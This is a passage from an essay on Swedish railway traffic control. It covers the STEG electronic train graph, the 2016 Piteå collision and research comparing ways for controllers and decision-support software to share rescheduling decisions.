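STEG, the electronic version, shows this graph on a large screen, with the future above a line that marks the present and the past below it. A train's line turns from white to yellow if the train conflicts with another. The controller can drag the line to a different time, move the train to another track, or reserve track for maintenance. The system then calculates how the change affects every other train (Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, 2010, *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control*).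 When a planned movement is due, the software sends the commands to the signalling, and the interlocking still blocks any unsafe route.

The software carries out the current plan and does not change it unless asked. Controllers using British automatic route setting have to guess which route it will set next, but with STEG they can see on the graph what the software will do and edit the plan directly.

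### Trials in Norrköping and Boden

Banverket first used STEG in April 2008 at its control centre in Norrköping, on a single- and double-track stretch of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden. According to Uppsala University's *STEG*, the team evaluated the system in May, made changes, and began a second test in September. At the end of the year, they evaluated it again by observing, interviewing and filming controllers, giving them questionnaires, logging their actions and having them keep diaries.

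STEG's developers concluded that it supported the work efficiently and that the people involved accepted it well. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own system, and acceptance does not show that trains ran more punctually or that controllers understood the traffic better.

A second control centre, at Boden in the far north, adopted STEG in 2010, partly by chance. The mining company LKAB wanted to test a system for sending information to drivers on the Iron Ore Line, and STEG was ready at the right time. The driver system was later dropped, but the controllers liked STEG and kept it.

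Not all controllers used automatic execution. Statens haverikommission's *Kollision mellan tåg 9207 och tåg 6032 på sträckan Piteå–Arnemark* (2017), a report by Sweden's accident investigators, explains that Boden made it optional because it was not reliable enough. Controllers who left it off planned in STEG and then entered the commands by hand in a separate system. They did the planning part of control by re-planning, but without the automation that was meant to free up time for it.

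### The collision near Piteå

On 21 September 2016 a controller at Boden was using STEG in this way. He had worked alone for about two weeks. The timetable had one freight train, 9207, waiting at Arnemark while another, 6032, came up the single track from Piteå. Train 9207 was about 20 minutes early, so he re-planned it to run through to Piteå first. The change was sensible, and the rules allowed it.

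- **4:43 pm.** The driver of 9207 reported trouble with the train's protection equipment, which was delaying him. The controller did not change the plan.
- **5:01.** The driver of 6032 called, wanting to get ready to leave Piteå. The controller updated the plan from the latest train positions. The line for 9207 jumped to where the train really was, and STEG showed a possible conflict with 6032. He took the update for an error and dragged the line straight back, so that 9207 appeared to have arrived.
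- **5:08.** He opened STEG's history to check where 9207 was, and saw the line he had moved.
- **5:18.** The trains collided. Train 6032 had managed to stop, but 9207 was still doing about 50 km/h. The three people on board had minor injuries.

The signal at Piteå had stayed red because train 9207 was on the line. The controller thought a track circuit was faulty and gave train 6032 permission to pass the signal. As at Heaton Norris, a verbal permission had bypassed the interlocking. A colleague had asked the controller twice whether the line was clear. The controller relied on a paper form that listed drivers working in the yard but not their train numbers, and he mistook one of those drivers for the driver of 9207.

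Statens haverikommission headed one section of its analysis "planning at the expense of monitoring". In the hour before the collision, the controller had scrolled so far into the future that his screen showed little of what had already happened. Kaber and Endsley's students seem to have lost track of the present in the same way when they queued up work for a computer. A risk analysis done before STEG was introduced considered the stress of switching between planning and executing but classed it as harmless.

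The collision is weak evidence against control by re-planning as its designers intended it, because automatic execution was off, the traffic controller was new, and his training had not made clear which of his records to trust. Boden also had no working simulator for its signalling display.

However, it does expose a flaw in the graph, where the same line could represent either what the controller wanted a train to do or what he believed it had done. The developers had deliberately left out plausibility checks to give controllers the same freedom they had on paper. But on paper, controllers drew each train's actual progress by hand, and the investigators thought this had probably given them a better sense of what the marks meant. Separating the plan from the record more firmly might have helped, for example by locking the last reported position of train 9207, just outside Arnemark, so that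 nobody could drag it away.

### Sending the plan to the driver

Trafikverket, the agency that succeeded Banverket, later tested whether drivers could follow the controller's plan as it changed. *Operativt beslutsstöd i realtid* (Angel, 2020) reports a trial on two single-track routes in autumn 2020. When a controller edited the graph, the driver's advisory system turned the new times into a recommended speed. Controllers and drivers made fewer and shorter phone calls, and controllers did not have the extra workload they had feared. The trial was too small for statistical conclusions. Changes took several minutes to reach the cab, a delay Angel considered unacceptable.

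More troublingly, controllers fairly often went back to the paper graph during disruptions, when re-planning should be most useful. Some had not been trained on the electronic graph, and controllers had warned beforehand that heavy re-planning might take more work on screen than on paper. The interface or the training may therefore explain the return to paper better than any flaw in the idea behind the electronic graph.

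Transrail, a Swedish company, described STEG as a prototype that was not built for large-scale use and could not handle big-city areas. Trafikverket nevertheless decided to introduce the electronic graph at all its control centres, to prepare staff for a new national traffic control system. In December 2020, more than twelve years after the first trial, the rollout was still under way and the national system was not yet in place.

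### Software that looks for solutions

STEG shows the controller a conflict and calculates the effects of a change, but the controller has to think of the change. Software can also propose changes. By 2009, a Swedish project called OAT+ was developing methods to suggest the best way to reschedule trains, and Banverket arranged for it to work with the STEG team, according to the National Transport Library's research database.

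AI4REALNET, a European research project, is studying AI for railways, power grids and air traffic control. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from the Swiss and German railways, explains the thinking behind this work. It describes two ways to reschedule trains after a disruption. In the first, AI monitors the traffic, decides what to change and carries it out. The supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings, such as which trains have priority and how long a delay must be before it acts.

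In the second arrangement, people and AI watch the traffic and work on solutions together. The AI can help controllers explore alternatives or check their own plans, and controllers can check the AI's plans against information it lacks. Mussi and colleagues argue that present decision-support systems often add to monotonous monitoring, and that simple explanations are not enough because users still have to take them on trust. They want controllers to be able to try things out and see the consequences.

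This proposal is well argued and comes from people who know the work, but it does not include a trial. The phrase "people and AI decide together" also covers designs that require very different things of the controller.

### One late train, three designs

Consider a single-track line with four stations, A, B, C and D, each ten minutes from the next. Trains can pass each other at B and C. A northbound train is due to leave A at 10:00 and a southbound train to leave D at 10:10, so they should pass at C at 10:20. At 10:08 the controller learns that the northbound train will leave A 12 minutes late.

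The trains can still pass at C, where the southbound train would have to wait, or they can pass at B, where the northbound train would wait instead. The southbound train also forms the 10:50 departure from A and needs five minutes there to turn round. Ignoring the time it takes to pass, the choice works out as follows:

| | Pass at C | Pass at B |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound train reaches D | 10:42, 12 minutes late | 10:50, 20 minutes late |
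| Southbound train reaches A | 10:52, 12 minutes late | 10:40, on time |
| Its next trip leaves A | 10:57, 7 minutes late | 10:50, on time |
| Extra delay from the choice | 12 + 7 = 19 minutes | 8 minutes |

The northbound guard has also phoned to say 30 passengers need the 10:45 bus from D, and there isn't another for three hours. The software has no information about the bus. For the southbound train to run through C without braking, the controller has to decide by about 10:18.

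**The machine recommends and the person approves.** The software suggests passing at B because that saves 11 minutes. The controller can accept this by pressing a button, but judging it properly requires knowing where both trains are, what the software was minimising and what it left out. A controller who remembers the bus may reject the suggestion, but there is no reminder of it on the screen.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives two reasons to expect careless approval. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them, and people are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. Both findings come from outside railways, but a controller who gets a good suggestion every few minutes seems likely to develop the same habits.

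**The controller proposes a plan and the software checks it for problems.** The controller thinks of the bus and keeps the passing place at C. The software then shows that the 10:50 from A will leave seven minutes late and that the plan adds 19 minutes of delay in all. The controller, who had forgotten about that departure, can keep the plan or change it. To propose anything, the controller must work out where the trains will be, and so already understands the situation when the software's assessment appears.

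STEG is a simple critic of this kind, since it marks conflicts in the controller's own plan. At Piteå, the system displayed the conflict between the two trains, but the controller dismissed it within moments because he was sure he was right. People who have already committed to a plan may look for reasons to keep it, and a critic that is often wrong makes this easier.

**The machine sets out the evidence and the person chooses.** Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The software gives the evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider, without recommending one. It would show the northbound train's 10:42 arrival at D as evidence for C, and the 19 minutes of extra delay as evidence against it. It could also show that if the northbound train lost four more minutes, it would arrive at 10:46 and the extra delay would rise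 to 27 minutes.

That last piece of evidence matters a lot to this controller, because the passengers would then miss the bus anyway. The controller might decide that a three-minute margin is too small, have the trains pass at B, and ring the bus company to ask the driver to wait. The software would not have suggested that option. But the controller has to read and weigh all this before 10:18, probably while looking after other trains. A list of pros and cons also helps only if the controller knows which of them matter.

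If the controller is busy and does nothing, all three designs keep the old plan and the trains pass at C. If the software instead acted unless somebody vetoed it, they would pass at B. A railway should choose this default deliberately, because it will determine the outcome in many cases on a badly disrupted day.

### Faster decisions with less awareness

The best-known recent test of AI advice in a control room used a simulated chemical plant. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people dealt with faults such as a failed pressure controller. Everyone had written procedures on the screen, and one group also had an AI panel that showed the likely cause, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and the exact setting to use. Participants in that group acknowledged the advice and then carried it out, which made it a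 recommend-and-approve design.

The group with AI reacted sooner, recovered faster, followed the correct settings more accurately and had fewer alarms. They also found the work less demanding. But they scored lower on situation awareness and on a measure of overall performance that reflected how correctly they stabilised the plant. When they faced a second serious alarm as well as the first, they had difficulty following the advice precisely and recovering the plant.

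Critics of recommendation would predict this pattern, but the study is early and rather untidy. According to its abstract, AI support increased situation awareness, but its comparison of the groups showed the opposite. The awareness scores came from questionnaires rather than a test like SAGAT. In one place, the paper also defines overall performance by recovery time, on which the AI group did better. The two groups were about equal in whether they recovered the plant and in how serious the consequences were.

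Within the AI group, people who acknowledged the advice more often tended to score higher on awareness. This does not fit the idea that following a machine always reduces understanding, though people who already understood the situation well may have had more time to respond to the panel. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as the best available, so the experiment cannot show how harmful lower awareness would be when the advice is wrong.

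Other evidence for AI advice is more straightforward. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. They made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time. A railway could not reasonably ignore gains that large just because controllers' awareness might suffer.

Little of this research involves railways. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, analysed 25 studies from the previous decade that dealt with awareness, trust or explanations. Only two were about railways, and only three covered awareness, trust and explanations together. They counted 11 that involved users in assessing the system. The argument that systems should criticise a traffic controller's plan or provide evidence, rather than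 recommend a plan, is therefore mostly extrapolated from other kinds of work.

### Is there time to plan?

The most practical objection to active planning is the time it takes. Suppose a controller needs two minutes to understand a conflict and edit the plan. Ten conflicts an hour would take 20 minutes, which is manageable. Thirty would fill the hour and leave no time for phone calls, track workers or level crossings. Approving a suggestion might take ten seconds, so the same thirty conflicts would take five minutes.

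Automatic execution recovers some of that time, so leaving it off at Boden mattered. Sending the plan to drivers recovers more by replacing phone calls, but only if it arrives quickly. If the trains are to pass at B, the northbound driver can save energy by taking 18 minutes to get there instead of hurrying and then waiting eight minutes. The train leaves A at 10:12. If the controller decides at 10:14 and the new plan takes four minutes to reach the cab, the train will already have covered more than half the distance to B.

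Controllers may also plan worse than the software. The controller who keeps the passing place at C for the sake of the bus adds 11 minutes of delay compared with the software's choice, and a controller who had overlooked B would add the same 11 minutes with no benefit. On a busy line, software can compare far more combinations than a person can. Adding a person to the search does not always improve it, and the students in Kaber and Endsley's study did worse when they and the computer generated options together.

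One answer is to let the controller plan first and have the software suggest an alternative only if it is much better, say by five minutes or more. This would catch the overlooked option at B and leave small differences alone. A button that adopts the software's plan would defeat the purpose, however tempting it is to add one. Busy controllers would soon learn to enter any plan at all and press the button, so they would again be approving the software's plan.

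Even this may not be possible in heavy traffic. STEG's trouble with big-city areas came from a limit of the prototype, so the Swedish trials do not show whether people can re-plan a dense network. The line to Piteå had only nine trains on the day of the collision, although the controller was also responsible for a busier line.

On the densest lines, a railway might let software settle small conflicts within limits that the controller sets, such as holding no train for more than three minutes and never breaking a listed connection. The controller would plan the larger changes, where mistakes do the most harm and local knowledge is most useful. This gives up the rule that the software never changes the plan unasked, so the graph would have to mark every change the software made. If the software settled nearly everything, the controller would be back to monitoring and would face a large disruption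 with little practice at planning.
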